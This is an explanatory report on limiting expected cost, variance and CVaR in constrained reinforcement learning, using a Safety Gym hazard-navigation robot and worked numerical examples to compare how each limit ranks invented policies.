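# Variance, CVaR and expected-cost constraints in reinforcement learning

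## Rewards, costs and the three kinds of risk limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The standard goal is to find the behavior with the highest average total reward. But behavior with a high average can still lead to rare disasters, and in robotics or power grid control the designer may care most about those disasters. Researchers therefore add a limit to the problem, often on the expected cost, the variance of the outcome, or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst outcomes.

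### A robot among hazards

A small navigation task is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for research on safe learning, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot on a flat floor has to drive into a goal circle. Each time it gets there, a new goal appears elsewhere and the rest of the layout stays the same. The floor also has circular hazards, which the robot can drive through. The simulator shuffles the layout at the start of every episode (one run, here 1,000 time steps). As *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes, the hazards often lie on the way to the goal, so the robot often has to take a slower route to avoid them.

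The simulator returns two separate signals, a reward and a cost. The reward has a small part for moving towards the goal and a large part for reaching it. The cost is 1 at every step in which the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise.

The mathematical model behind this is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward for each state and action, and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For the robot, the state is its position and motion plus the positions of the goal and the hazards, of which its sensors give a coarse, lidar-like view. An action is an amount of turning and an amount of forward or backward drive. The agent acts according to a policy, which gives the probability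 of each action in each state. Adding the cost signal and a limit on it makes the model a constrained Markov decision process.

Two totals describe an episode. The return G is the sum of the rewards, and the episode cost C is the sum of the costs:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

C = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₉₉₉

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and γ = 1 means no discounting. Discounting a safety cost is a questionable practice. At γ = 0.99, a hazard step at time 500 has a weight of about 0.007, and a robot that stayed in a hazard for the whole episode would have a discounted cost of about 100 instead of 1,000. Ray and colleagues leave the cost undiscounted. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) discounts the cost in a CVaR problem meant for finance and marketing. It does not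 discount the cost in a problem that limits the probability of failure, because in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

Both G and C are random, because the floor differs from run to run and the policy may choose its actions at random. A trained robot therefore has a distribution of returns and a distribution of costs. The rest of this report is about which feature of such a distribution to limit.

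The agent usually learns by policy gradient. Its policy is a function, typically a neural network, with adjustable parameters θ. The algorithm runs some episodes, uses them to estimate the direction in which a small change in θ would raise the expected return fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. In effect, actions that led to a better return than expected become more likely. A learned function called the critic supplies this expectation by predicting future reward from a state, or from a state and an action. Methods that combine a critic with a policy, the actor, are called actor-critic methods. According to *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh, 2014), the critic makes the gradient estimate less noisy but adds some bias. An agent with a cost limit often has a second critic, which predicts future cost.

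### The limits, one formula each

An expected-cost constraint puts a ceiling, the cost budget d, on the mean episode cost:

E[C] ≤ d

Ray and colleagues set d = 25, so the robot may spend an average of 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards, or 2.5 per cent of its time. This number is a convention, since Safety Gym supplies only the cost signal and the designer chooses the threshold. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reused the robots and the goal task, and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses 1,000 steps and a limit of 25. Among newer benchmarks, *CRAX* (2026) keeps hazard costs but lets the user tighten or loosen the budget to change the difficulty.

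A variance cap limits how widely the outcome scatters around its mean:

Var(C) = E[C²] − (E[C])² ≤ v

The cap can also apply to the return, and Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh cap Var(G) instead of Var(C). Var(C) is in squared hazard steps, an awkward unit, so people often quote its square root, the standard deviation.

The last two measures look only at the bad end of the distribution. Here α always stands for the share of worst episodes, so α = 0.1 means the worst 10 per cent. The value at risk (VaR) is the cost level that at most a share α of episodes exceed:

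VaR(C) = the smallest z for which P(C > z) ≤ α

A ceiling on the VaR is the same thing as a limit on the probability of a cost above that ceiling, which engineers know as a chance constraint. The CVaR is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes, and a CVaR constraint requires it to stay below a budget. Its formula looks less obvious than its description:

CVaR(C) = the minimum over ν of { ν + (1/α) · E[max(C − ν, 0)] }

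Suppose a trained robot runs 100 episodes, of which 80 have a cost of 5, 15 have a cost of 60 and 5 have a cost of 240. The mean cost is 25, exactly on budget. The variance is 2,815 and the standard deviation is about 53. At α = 0.1 the VaR is 60, because only 5 per cent of episodes cost more than 60 while 20 per cent cost more than 5. The worst ten episodes are the five at 240 and five of those at 60, so the CVaR is 150. If the five worst episodes had cost 900 each, the VaR would still be 60, but the CVaR would be 480.

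In the formula, ν is a trial threshold. When ν = 60, five per cent of episodes exceed it by 180, so the average excess over all episodes is 9. Dividing 9 by 0.1 gives 90, and adding ν gives 150. Thresholds of 40 and 100 both give 170. The formula reaches its minimum when ν equals the VaR, here 60, and that minimum is the CVaR, here 150. This form is useful because an algorithm can search for ν and the policy together, without first having to know where the tail begins.

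The papers differ in what they mean by α and in how they define CVaR. Many use α for the confidence level, the share of episodes *outside* the tail, so their 0.9 is 0.1 here. Chow and colleagues do this in their formula, which has 1/(1 − α) where the one above has 1/α, but then describe the result as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses. The formula and the description agree only when α is one half. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define the CVaR as the mean of the outcomes above the VaR. For a continuous distribution that is the same quantity, but for the invented robot it would be 240 instead of 150, because it leaves out the episodes that cost exactly 60, the VaR. Such ties do happen, because hazard counts are whole numbers.

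### A fixed price or a fixed limit

An older and simpler way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to penalise it. The designer picks a weight λ, and the agent maximises E[G] − λE[C], where λ is the amount of reward deducted for each hazard step.

Suppose a shortcut through a hazard takes ten hazard steps and gains the robot one unit of reward. With a penalty weight of 0.05 per hazard step, the total penalty is 0.5 and the robot takes the shortcut. With a weight of 0.2, the total is 2 and the robot goes round. A designer who wants at most 25 hazard steps per episode can't tell in advance which weight will achieve this, because the result depends on how many shortcuts there are, how much each one gains, and how well the robot has learned to steer. Ray and colleagues' main complaint about fixed penalties is that no formula gives the right weight for a desired level of safety before training. Too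 small a weight leaves the agent unsafe, and too large a one may stop it from learning anything. They add that a weight that works for the finished policy does not guarantee safe behaviour during training.

A constraint lets the designer specify an acceptable outcome without choosing the size of the penalty. OpenAI illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed, high enough pay per trip can make reckless driving worthwhile. With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. This adjustable fine is the multiplier, a penalty weight on the limited quantity that rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The same method works when the limited quantity is a variance or a CVaR, at least in theory.

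One argument for limits, made by Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh, is that an upper bound on the variance is usually more natural to state than the ideal exchange rate between mean and variance. Prashanth and Fu give the example of traffic signals, where the bound is a tolerable variability of delay. The argument seems right for traffic and for hazard steps. It is less clear for the variance of an abstract reward, where a designer may have no better idea of what cap to set than of what weight to use, and Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh decline to call any one formulation best for all problems. Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which less cost makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A budget can express this, while a fixed penalty still applies to every hazard step, however few remain.

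### The occupancy measure

Another way to describe a policy is by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure gives, for each pair of a state and an action, the share of time that the policy spends there. For episodes of T steps it is the probability of being in state s and taking action a, averaged over the steps:

occupancy(s, a) = (1/T) · Σₜ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

In discounted problems, the average weights step t by (1 − γ)γᵗ instead of 1/T, so early steps count more. Without discounting, the expected cost is T times the sum of each state-action pair's share multiplied by its cost. A budget of 25 in 1,000 steps therefore limits the share of time in hazards to 0.025.

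This makes the expected-cost constraint mathematically convenient, because the mean reward and the mean cost are both weighted sums of the same shares. The variance and CVaR of the episode cost can't be written as such sums, because the shares are averaged over episodes and so don't show whether the hazard steps were spread across many episodes or concentrated in one.

### Where the limits come from

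The practice of weighing a mean against a variance comes from finance, where Harry Markowitz introduced it in his 1952 article on portfolio selection. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, gave a formula for the variance of the discounted return and a two-state example of why the usual step-by-step improvement of a policy can fail once the goal includes variance. Kawai and Katoh (1987), in *Variance Constrained Markov Decision Process*, capped the long-run variance of the reward per step. *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* used a penalty instead and stated the problem in terms of state-action frequencies, also called occupancy measures. The standard reference on expected-cost limits is Altman (1999), *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which characterised the occupancy measures that policies can achieve and so turned the finite problem into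 a linear program. CVaR also came from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to compute the VaR and minimise the CVaR together, using the formula with ν, and noted that the method would also work outside finance.

### Randomness and ignorance

An episode may turn out badly because the floor layout was unlucky, with hazards all round the goal, or because the simulator was wrong about the real robot, which skids where the simulated one grips. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes these two sources of variance. Internal variance is the variance of the total reward over many runs of the same policy from the same state, when the model is perfectly known. Parametric variance is the variance of the policy's expected value across many models, each fitted to a fresh set of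 data. Using more data for each fit reduces the parametric variance.

Data from a mail-order firm show that error in the estimated model can matter more than the randomness of individual outcomes. The firm had records of over 160 million transactions and wanted to know the future profit per customer under its mailing policy. With 1.7 million customers, the randomness of individual purchases averaged out, so only the model error was of interest. Estimates from segments of about 1.5 million transactions had a standard deviation of 5.1 per cent of the profit, which fell only to 2.9 per cent with segments of 16 million.

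The robot's case is the opposite, because its simulator is known exactly and its costs vary with the layouts and the actions. The limits on expected cost, variance and CVaR defined above address this variation. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh assign uncertainty about the model's parameters to a separate field, robust Markov decision processes. A designer can bring some of that uncertainty under the limits, for instance by having the simulator draw the floor's grip at random in each episode, but the limits then cover it only as far as the chosen range of grips is realistic. If the real floor's grip is outside that range, a CVaR of 20 in simulation does not guarantee the same value on the real floor.

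### The order of the work

To set such a limit, a designer first chooses the quantity to limit, either the return or a separate episode cost, and then the measure to apply to it (mean, variance or CVaR). The training algorithm must then estimate that measure from sampled episodes, since nobody can calculate it exactly for anything as complicated as the robot's floor. In the general scheme that Prashanth and Fu describe, the algorithm updates the multiplier using the estimated risk and the policy using an estimate of the risk's gradient, so an error in either estimate directly affects training. The last step is to test the finished policy on fresh episodes, because the estimates used in training came from earlier versions of it.

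## Choosing which quantity to limit

A constraint can apply to the reward or to a separate cost, and to the total over an episode or the amount at a single step. This choice matters as much as the choice between variance, CVaR and expected value, because a policy can satisfy a limit on one quantity and violate the same kind of limit on another.

### Reward or cost

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh cap the variance of the return, which measures how predictable the reward is. Suppose a reckless robot drives through the same hazards in every episode and always collects a return of 20. Its return has zero variance, however many hazard steps it takes. A careful robot that never enters a hazard may have returns anywhere from 8 to 16, because some floors need longer detours than others, so a tight cap would reject it while accepting the reckless robot.

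Sometimes the designer wants predictability, as with delays at traffic signals. In Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh's traffic simulations, the algorithms with a variance cap reduced the variance of the long-term cost, which depended on the number of vehicles in the system, but raised its average compared with versions that ignored risk. Drivers would in effect have more predictable delays, but the delays would be longer on average.

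To turn the variance of the return into a safety measure, the designer has to price harm into the reward, for instance by deducting an amount λ for each hazard step. Without discounting, the variance becomes:

Var(G − λC) = Var(G) + λ²Var(C) − 2λCov(G, C)

The covariance Cov(G, C) is positive when episodes with a high return also tend to have a high cost, for example when shortcuts through hazards save time. The last term then reduces the variance, and some penalties can hide the harm completely. Suppose a robot takes shortcuts in half its episodes, with a return of 20 and 40 hazard steps. In the other half it goes around the hazards, with a return of 12 and no hazard steps. With a penalty of 0.2 per hazard step, both kinds of episode have a penalised return of 12, so the variance is zero. With a penalty of 0.5, the penalised returns are 0 and 12, and the variance is 36. But if the robot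 took the shortcuts in every episode, the variance would again be zero, and only the low mean would reflect the harm.

Limiting a separate cost signal avoids having to decide how much reward a unit of cost is worth, and it leaves the return free to vary. Recent papers often do this. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, limits the probability of a high cumulative cost. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limits the CVaR of the episode cost for a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal among eight cylindrical obstacles.

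The designer still has to choose a cost that measures the right thing. In He and colleagues' simulation, the cost is 1 at every step in which the robot is within 0.5 metres of an obstacle, and a distance below 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the episode. The wider threshold gives the agent something to learn from before it crashes. But a long drive close to an obstacle can add up to a higher cost than a crash, because a crash ends the episode. This may be why the method with the lowest average cost, 1.17 per episode, did not have the fewest collisions. It collided in 4.0 per cent of episodes, while He and colleagues' own method had an average cost of 1.52 and collided in 1.7 per cent. Both collision rates had a standard deviation of 4.9 points across five training runs, so the ranking could easily change with more runs. Even then, a crash could still add less cost than a long drive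 near an obstacle, so a designer who cares mainly about crashes should limit them separately or give them a much larger cost.

### Whole episodes or single steps

The same reward or cost can vary between episodes or within them. The episode variance is simply Var(G), or E[(G − E[G])²], the variance of the episode total. The per-step variance measures how far the rewards at single steps scatter around the average reward per step, m = E[G]/T, where T is the number of steps and there is no discounting:

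per-step variance = (1/T) · E[(r₀ − m)² + (r₁ − m)² + … + (r_T₋₁ − m)²]

You can picture it as the variance of all the rewards pooled from every step of every episode. For a process that never ends, T grows without limit and this becomes the long-run variance that Kawai and Katoh capped.

The discounted version gives early steps more weight. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, call it the reward volatility:

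J = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

discounted per-step variance = (1 − γ) · E[(r₀ − J)² + γ(r₁ − J)² + γ²(r₂ − J)² + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so J is a weighted average of the rewards at each step. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021) point out in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that the discounted version equals, up to a constant factor, the long-run average reward of an endless process that jumps back to a starting state with probability 1 − γ at every step.

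Both forms of per-step variance depend only on the occupancy measure, which is not enough to determine the episode variance.

### Two policies that change places

A ten-step task shows how much the two variances can differ. Policy P receives rewards of 0 and 2 alternately, so its return is always 10. Policy Q flips a coin at the start of each episode and then receives 0.5 at every step or 1.5 at every step, so its return is 5 or 15.

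| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0, 2, 0, 2, … | all 0.5 or all 1.5 |
| Mean return | 10 | 10 |
| Per-step variance | 1 | 0.25 |
| Episode variance | 0 | 25 |

The average reward per step is 1 under both policies. Each of P's rewards is 1 away from that average and each of Q's is 0.5 away, so the per-step variances are 1² = 1 and 0.5² = 0.25. The average return is 10 under both policies. P's return is always 10 and Q's is always 5 away from it, so the episode variances are 0 and 5² = 25. A cap of 0.5 on per-step variance therefore allows only Q, while a cap of 10 on episode variance allows only P.

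The right cap depends on how the harm occurs. Suppose the numbers are radiation doses to a robot's electronics instead of rewards. If the electronics fail once the total dose passes 12, policy P is always safe and policy Q destroys the robot in half its episodes. If they fail when the dose in a single step passes 1.8, P destroys the robot in every episode and Q never does.

Bisi and colleagues give a similar reason from finance. An investor who looks only at the year's profit can accept large swings during the year, but a bank that has to watch its positions every day can't. They also construct a deterministic example with two routes whose episode variance is zero. One route includes a temporary loss of 10, which makes its per-step variance 100 times that of the other. If that route has even a slightly higher total return, an agent that weighs mean return against episode variance will always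 take it.

Per-step variance also counts predictable changes in reward as risk. Nothing about policy P is random, but its rewards alternate regularly, and this raises its per-step variance. In the hazard task, each large reward for reaching a goal adds to the per-step variance, so a robot that hardly moves would score very well on this measure.

### How far one variance bounds the other

The two variances are not completely independent. For an episode of T steps without discounting,

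episode variance ≤ T² × per-step variance.

The proof takes a few lines. Write xₜ = rₜ − m for the deviation at step t. The deviations in an episode add up to G − E[G], because m is E[G]/T. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of a sum of T numbers is at most T times the sum of their squares, so

(G − E[G])² = (x₀ + … + x_T₋₁)² ≤ T · (x₀² + … + x_T₋₁²).

When we take the expectation of both sides, the left side becomes the episode variance. On the right, the expected sum of squares is T times the per-step variance, and multiplying by the other T makes this T² times the per-step variance.

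The two sides are equal when all the deviations within an episode are the same, as they are for policy Q, where 10² × 0.25 = 25. For policy P, the positive and negative deviations cancel, so the true episode variance is 0, while the bound is 100.

Bisi and colleagues prove the discounted version:

variance of the discounted return ≤ discounted per-step variance / (1 − γ)²

The same argument applies when the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which sum to 1/(1 − γ), replace the T equal weights. At γ = 0.99, the per-step variance is multiplied by 10,000.

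A designer can use the bound to guarantee an episode cap by setting a strict enough per-step cap. In the ten-step task, a per-step cap of 0.1 guarantees an episode variance of at most 10, but it is so strict that it rejects both policies, including P, whose total never varies. A low episode variance does not limit the per-step variance. Bisi and colleagues give the example of a share price that moves a great deal during the day but ends where it began.

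Lowering the per-step variance lowers the upper bound on the episode variance, but it can raise the episode variance itself. Switching from P to Q cuts the per-step variance from 1 to 0.25 and the bound from 100 to 25, but raises the episode variance from 0 to 25. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy with the smallest per-step variance may not have the smallest episode variance. They still use per-step variance as a stand-in because it involves the squares of single rewards, which are easier to handle in training than the squares of whole returns.

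Per-step variance can work well in practice as a stand-in for episode variance. Bisi and colleagues trained agents to divide money between a safe asset and a risky one that the agent could not sell before maturity. They compared an algorithm that penalises per-step variance with an older one that penalises episode variance, at several penalty strengths. The two achieved almost the same trade-offs between mean return and episode variance, and the per-step algorithm did better on per-step variance. This was one simplified portfolio task, and the results could be quite different in a task where an early event decides the whole episode, as the coin does for policy Q.

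### Costs that are only 0 or 1

For the hazard cost, the per-step variance gives no information beyond the mean. If the robot spends a share p of its steps in hazards, then a share p of the single-step costs are ones and the rest are zeros, so their variance is p(1 − p). A robot that averages 25 hazard steps per 1,000-step episode has p = 0.025 and a per-step variance of about 0.0244, whether it spends 25 steps in hazards in every episode or 1,000 steps in one episode out of 40. Because this variance increases with p as long as p is below one half, capping it in that range is equivalent to capping the expected cost.

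Those two robots have episode variances of 0 and 24,375, and the higher figure is the maximum under the bound. A designer who worries about hazard steps being concentrated in a few episodes therefore has to limit some feature of the episode total.

### CVaR over single steps

The same choice arises with CVaR. The usual version averages the worst episodes. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, instead constrain the average of the worst single steps, weighted by the discounted occupancy measure. They describe this as the risk at a random time. If the process is stopped at a random step, with early steps more likely than late ones, the single-step CVaR is the average reward or cost at that step over the worst share α of cases. They credit the unconstrained form of the idea to Bonetti and colleagues.

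If the numbers for policies P and Q are costs, the two versions of CVaR again rank the policies differently. At α = 0.1 and without discounting, the episode CVaR is 10 for P and 15 for Q, because half of Q's episodes cost 15. The single-step CVaR is 2 for P and 1.5 for Q. Only P satisfies a ceiling of 12 on the episode CVaR, and only Q satisfies a ceiling of 1.8 on the single-step CVaR.

The single-step version suits quantities that are dangerous at any one moment, such as speed, which Lee and colleagues limit for simulated walking robots. As α approaches 0, this version approaches the worst value the policy can produce at any time in the episode.

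The single-step CVaR is much less informative for the navigation tasks, where the cost of each step is 0 or 1. If 2.5 per cent of steps are in hazards and α = 0.1, the worst tenth of steps contains all the hazard steps, and its average cost is 0.025/0.1 = 0.25. Every policy with the same share of hazard steps has the same single-step CVaR, however those steps are spread across episodes. When that share is below α, the single-step CVaR is the mean cost divided by α. The episode CVaR would distinguish such policies. It was 150 for the earlier robot with costs of 5, 60 and 240, and it would be 25 for a robot with 25 hazard steps in every episode.

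### Discounted training and undiscounted limits

A designer usually cares about undiscounted totals, such as the number of hazard steps in an episode, but training algorithms often use discounted ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that practitioners often get better results by training on the discounted return even when their goal is the undiscounted return, especially with deep neural networks. Discounting a safety cost, however, can reverse the ranking of two policies.

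Suppose one robot spends its first 20 steps in a hazard and another enters a hazard at step 400 and stays for 60 steps. With γ = 0.99, their discounted costs from the start of the episode are about 18.2 and 0.8. The second robot looks far safer, although it spends three times as long in a hazard.

Rescaling the budget to account for discounting only partly helps. If hazard steps are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, an undiscounted budget of 25 corresponds to a discounted budget of about 2.5, because the discount weights add up to about 100 instead of 1,000. The second robot easily meets that discounted budget but exceeds the undiscounted one by 35 steps.

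He et al. combine undiscounted and discounted costs. They limit the undiscounted cost of an episode and adjust the multiplier using undiscounted costs from recent episodes, but their critic predicts discounted future cost because this makes learning more stable. They say this mildly reduces the weight of later violations. That is fair for the near future, since at their γ of 0.99 a violation 20 steps ahead keeps about 82 per cent of its weight. But their episodes can last 300 steps, and a violation at the very end has only about 5 per cent of its weight when seen from the start. Late violations can still increase the multiplier, which raises the penalty on all costs, but the critic attributes little of their cost to the early actions that lead to them.

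The mismatch also affects variance methods. For the discounted per-step variance, the average reward J should give more weight to early steps. In one of their algorithms, Zhang and colleagues instead estimate J with a plain average of recent rewards. They note that ignoring the discount this way is common because it uses the data better. To check whether a finished policy meets the intended limit, the designer must add up its rewards or costs without the discount.

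## Comparing the three limits on the same policies

Suppose the designer has decided to limit the undiscounted episode cost but still has to choose whether to constrain its expected value, variance or CVaR. The five invented policies below all drive the same robot across the hazard floor, with the usual budget of 25 hazard steps.

| Policy | Episode cost | Mean | Variance | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.01 |
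|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 90% of episodes, 100 in 10% | 10 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 7 in 99% of episodes, 307 in 1% | 10 | 891 | 37 | 307 |
| C | 0 or 20, evenly | 10 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| D | always 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| E | always 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Most entries follow directly from the definitions. For B at α = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes is the 1 per cent that cost 307 plus another 9 per cent that cost 7, so the CVaR is (0.01 × 307 + 0.09 × 7)/0.1 = 37. At α = 0.01, the average includes only the episodes that cost 307, so the CVaR is 307.

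| Limit | Policies that meet it |
|---|---|
| Mean at most 25 | A, B, C, D |
| Variance at most 50 | D, E |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 at most 25 | C, D |

Only D meets all three limits. Every policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the mean limit, because the average of the worst episodes is never lower than the average of all episodes. No such relation holds for the variance cap. E meets the cap even though it has the highest mean, while C fails it even though it never exceeds the budget.

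### What each limit lets through

D and E have zero variance, like the reckless robot with its constant return, so the cap accepts both. A cap can even encourage extra harm. Policy C fails the cap because half its episodes are clean, and the robot could pass by spending 20 steps in a hazard in each of those episodes. Its cost would then always be 20, and the variance would drop from 100 to 0. A variance cap on the cost therefore also needs a limit on the mean. A mean limit of 25 and a variance cap of 100 together accept C and D, as the CVaR limit does.

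Policies A and B meet the mean limit, although their bad episodes cost 4 and 12 times the budget. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) warns that expected cost may not reliably indicate safe behaviour where safety is critical, and names CVaR and mean-variance as alternatives. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) says that the best policy under an expected-cost constraint can mix frequent, overly cautious behaviour with rare catastrophes. An extreme case is the earlier robot that spends one episode in 40 entirely in hazards and still meets the budget. Under this constraint, the agent has no reason to prefer a steadier policy with the same mean cost unless that policy earns more reward.

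A CVaR limit can also rule out the better robot. Over 1,000 episodes, B spends about 10,000 steps in hazards and D spends 24,000. If each hazard step wears the tyres by the same small amount and does no other damage, B is the better robot, but B violates the CVaR limit and D meets it. The mean is the right measure when harm adds up over many episodes and no single episode can do lasting damage.

### Why A and B change places

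A and B have the same mean, and their variances differ by 1 per cent, so no reasonable limit on those two quantities would separate them. Their CVaRs differ a great deal, and which policy has the higher CVaR depends on α. A CVaR limit of 50 at α = 0.1 accepts B and rejects A, while a limit of 150 at α = 0.01 does the opposite.

The change happens at about α = 0.032. For α between 0.01 and 0.1, the CVaR of A is 100 and the CVaR of B is 7 + 3/α, which exceeds 100 when α is below that value. Raising α lowers B's CVaR because the average then includes more ordinary episodes alongside the rare disaster.

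Which robot is safer depends on how many hazard steps the motor can survive. If it burns out after 150, A never loses a motor and B loses one in a hundred episodes. If it burns out after 50, A loses one in ten episodes and B still loses one in a hundred. A designer who knows roughly how much exposure the robot survives, and how often a failure is tolerable, can choose α and the limit accordingly. Without that knowledge, a designer who copies an α of 0.1 from another paper may miss the event that the limit was meant to prevent.

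### Coherent risk measures

Researchers in finance tried to settle such choices by asking what any sensible measure of risk must do. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, carried the idea over to robots. They imagine an agency that lets a robot operate only after its owner has deposited enough money to cover the possible costs. The risk is the size of the deposit, and the four properties are rules for setting it:

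- Monotonicity: if one robot costs no more than another whatever happens, its deposit must not be larger. Variance breaks this rule, since C never costs more than 20 and E always costs 40, but their variances are 100 and 0.
- Translation invariance: a fixed extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount. E costs 16 more than D in every episode and has the same variance.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit, as a change of units should. Doubling every cost multiplies the variance by four.
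- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is at most the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly. If two robots always have the same cost as each other, the variance of their total is four times the variance of one, not twice.

Of the properties that variance lacks, adding the mean restores only translation invariance. Majumdar and Pavone list the mean-variance measure as failing that property, but this seems to be a mistake, since adding a fixed cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

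CVaR has all four properties. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) credits the proof to Acerbi and Tasche. VaR is not subadditive. Suppose two robots each have a cost of 100 in 6 per cent of episodes and 0 otherwise, independently of each other. At α = 0.1, each robot's VaR is 0. The chance that at least one has a bad episode is 11.6 per cent, so the VaR of their total cost is 100. A fleet can therefore exceed a VaR limit that every robot in it meets. The CVaR is 60 for each robot and about 104 for the pair, which is below the sum of 120. Majumdar and Pavone note that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk in its guidelines in 2014.

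Like CVaR, the mean and the worst possible cost are coherent. Coherence is therefore an argument against variance, but it does not help a designer choose between an expected-cost constraint and a CVaR constraint.

*Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) explains that every coherent risk measure, including CVaR, equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it really is. At α = 0.1, the worst such distribution for B raises the chance of a cost of 307 from 1 to 10 per cent. The expected cost is then 0.1 × 307 + 0.9 × 7 = 37, which equals B's CVaR. A policy with a CVaR of at most 25 at this α therefore keeps its mean cost within 25 even if disasters are ten times as frequent as in the simulator. The guarantee does not cover outcomes that never occur in the simulator.

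Majumdar and Pavone add two more properties. Costs with the same distribution must have the same risk, and if two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum must equal the sum of their risks. The measures with all six properties are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. A designer who can't choose between α = 0.1 and α = 0.01 could limit the unweighted average of the two CVaRs, which is 100 for A and 172 for B.

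Majumdar and Pavone doubt whether subadditivity matters for low-level control. For example, a humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target. Since it can't do one task without the other, it makes no sense to assess the risk of each cost separately. However, they think monotonicity should hold in any robotics application.

### A gamble that cannot lose

The failure of monotonicity is easiest to see with rewards. Compare a gamble that pays 0 or 20 with equal probability and a sure payment of 0. The gamble can't turn out worse, and half the time it turns out better. Its mean is 10 and its variance is 100, so a mean-variance objective with a weight of 0.2 gives

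10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10

for the gamble and 0 for the sure payment. An agent trained on this objective would choose the sure 0. So would an agent with any weight above 0.1.

The result also depends on the unit. If the designer counts rewards in tens, the gamble pays 0 or 2, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. With the same weight of 0.2, the gamble now scores 0.8, so the agent takes it. Variance is not positively homogeneous, so anyone who rescales the rewards, as people often do to stabilise training, also has to rescale the weight.

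Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004) showed in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* that the mean-variance objective with weight λ respects monotonicity as long as no outcome lies more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. For λ = 0.2 that distance is 2.5, but the gamble's prize of 20 lies 10 above its mean. If the prize is x, the objective is x/2 − 0.2x²/4, which is highest at x = 5, so the agent would prefer a prize of 5 to a prize of 20.

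A mean-variance investor can also reduce her holding of an asset because its payoffs have improved. In one of Maccheroni and colleagues' examples, a risky asset has five possible payoffs, and the best one rises step by step from 1.05 to 3 while the others stay the same. As it rises, the investor cuts her holding from 2.08 times her wealth, which requires borrowing, to 0.06 times.

A reinforcement learning agent can often go further and throw away the surplus reward. A robot that has reached many goals early on an easy floor could stand still for the rest of the episode to keep its return close to the average. A variance cap on the return creates the same incentive as a variance penalty. Under a cap of 50, for instance, the 0-or-20 gamble is not allowed, but it would be if the agent reduced the prize to about 14.

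To fix this, Maccheroni and colleagues cap outcomes at a certain level before computing the mean and variance. The cap is the highest level at which the objective is still monotone. For the gamble with λ = 0.2 it is 5, so the gamble scores 2.5 − 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.25, more than the sure 0. In the portfolio example, as the best payoff rises, the repaired rule reduces the holding to 1.84 times wealth and then keeps it there. *Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* extends the rule to investors who can trade repeatedly, in markets with independent returns.

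### Does semivariance solve the problem?

A more familiar reply to the charge that variance punishes good surprises is to count only the bad ones. The semivariance of a cost is the average squared deviation above the mean, with deviations below it counted as zero:

semivariance = E[max(C − E[C], 0)²]

For a reward it counts deviations below the mean instead. The semideviation is its square root.

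Semivariance removes only part of the difficulty. The 0-or-20 gamble has a semivariance of 50, so with a weight of 0.2 it scores 10 − 10 = 0 and ties with the sure 0. With any higher weight it loses. A bigger prize still adds to the penalty, because it raises the mean and the outcome of 0 then falls further short of that mean.

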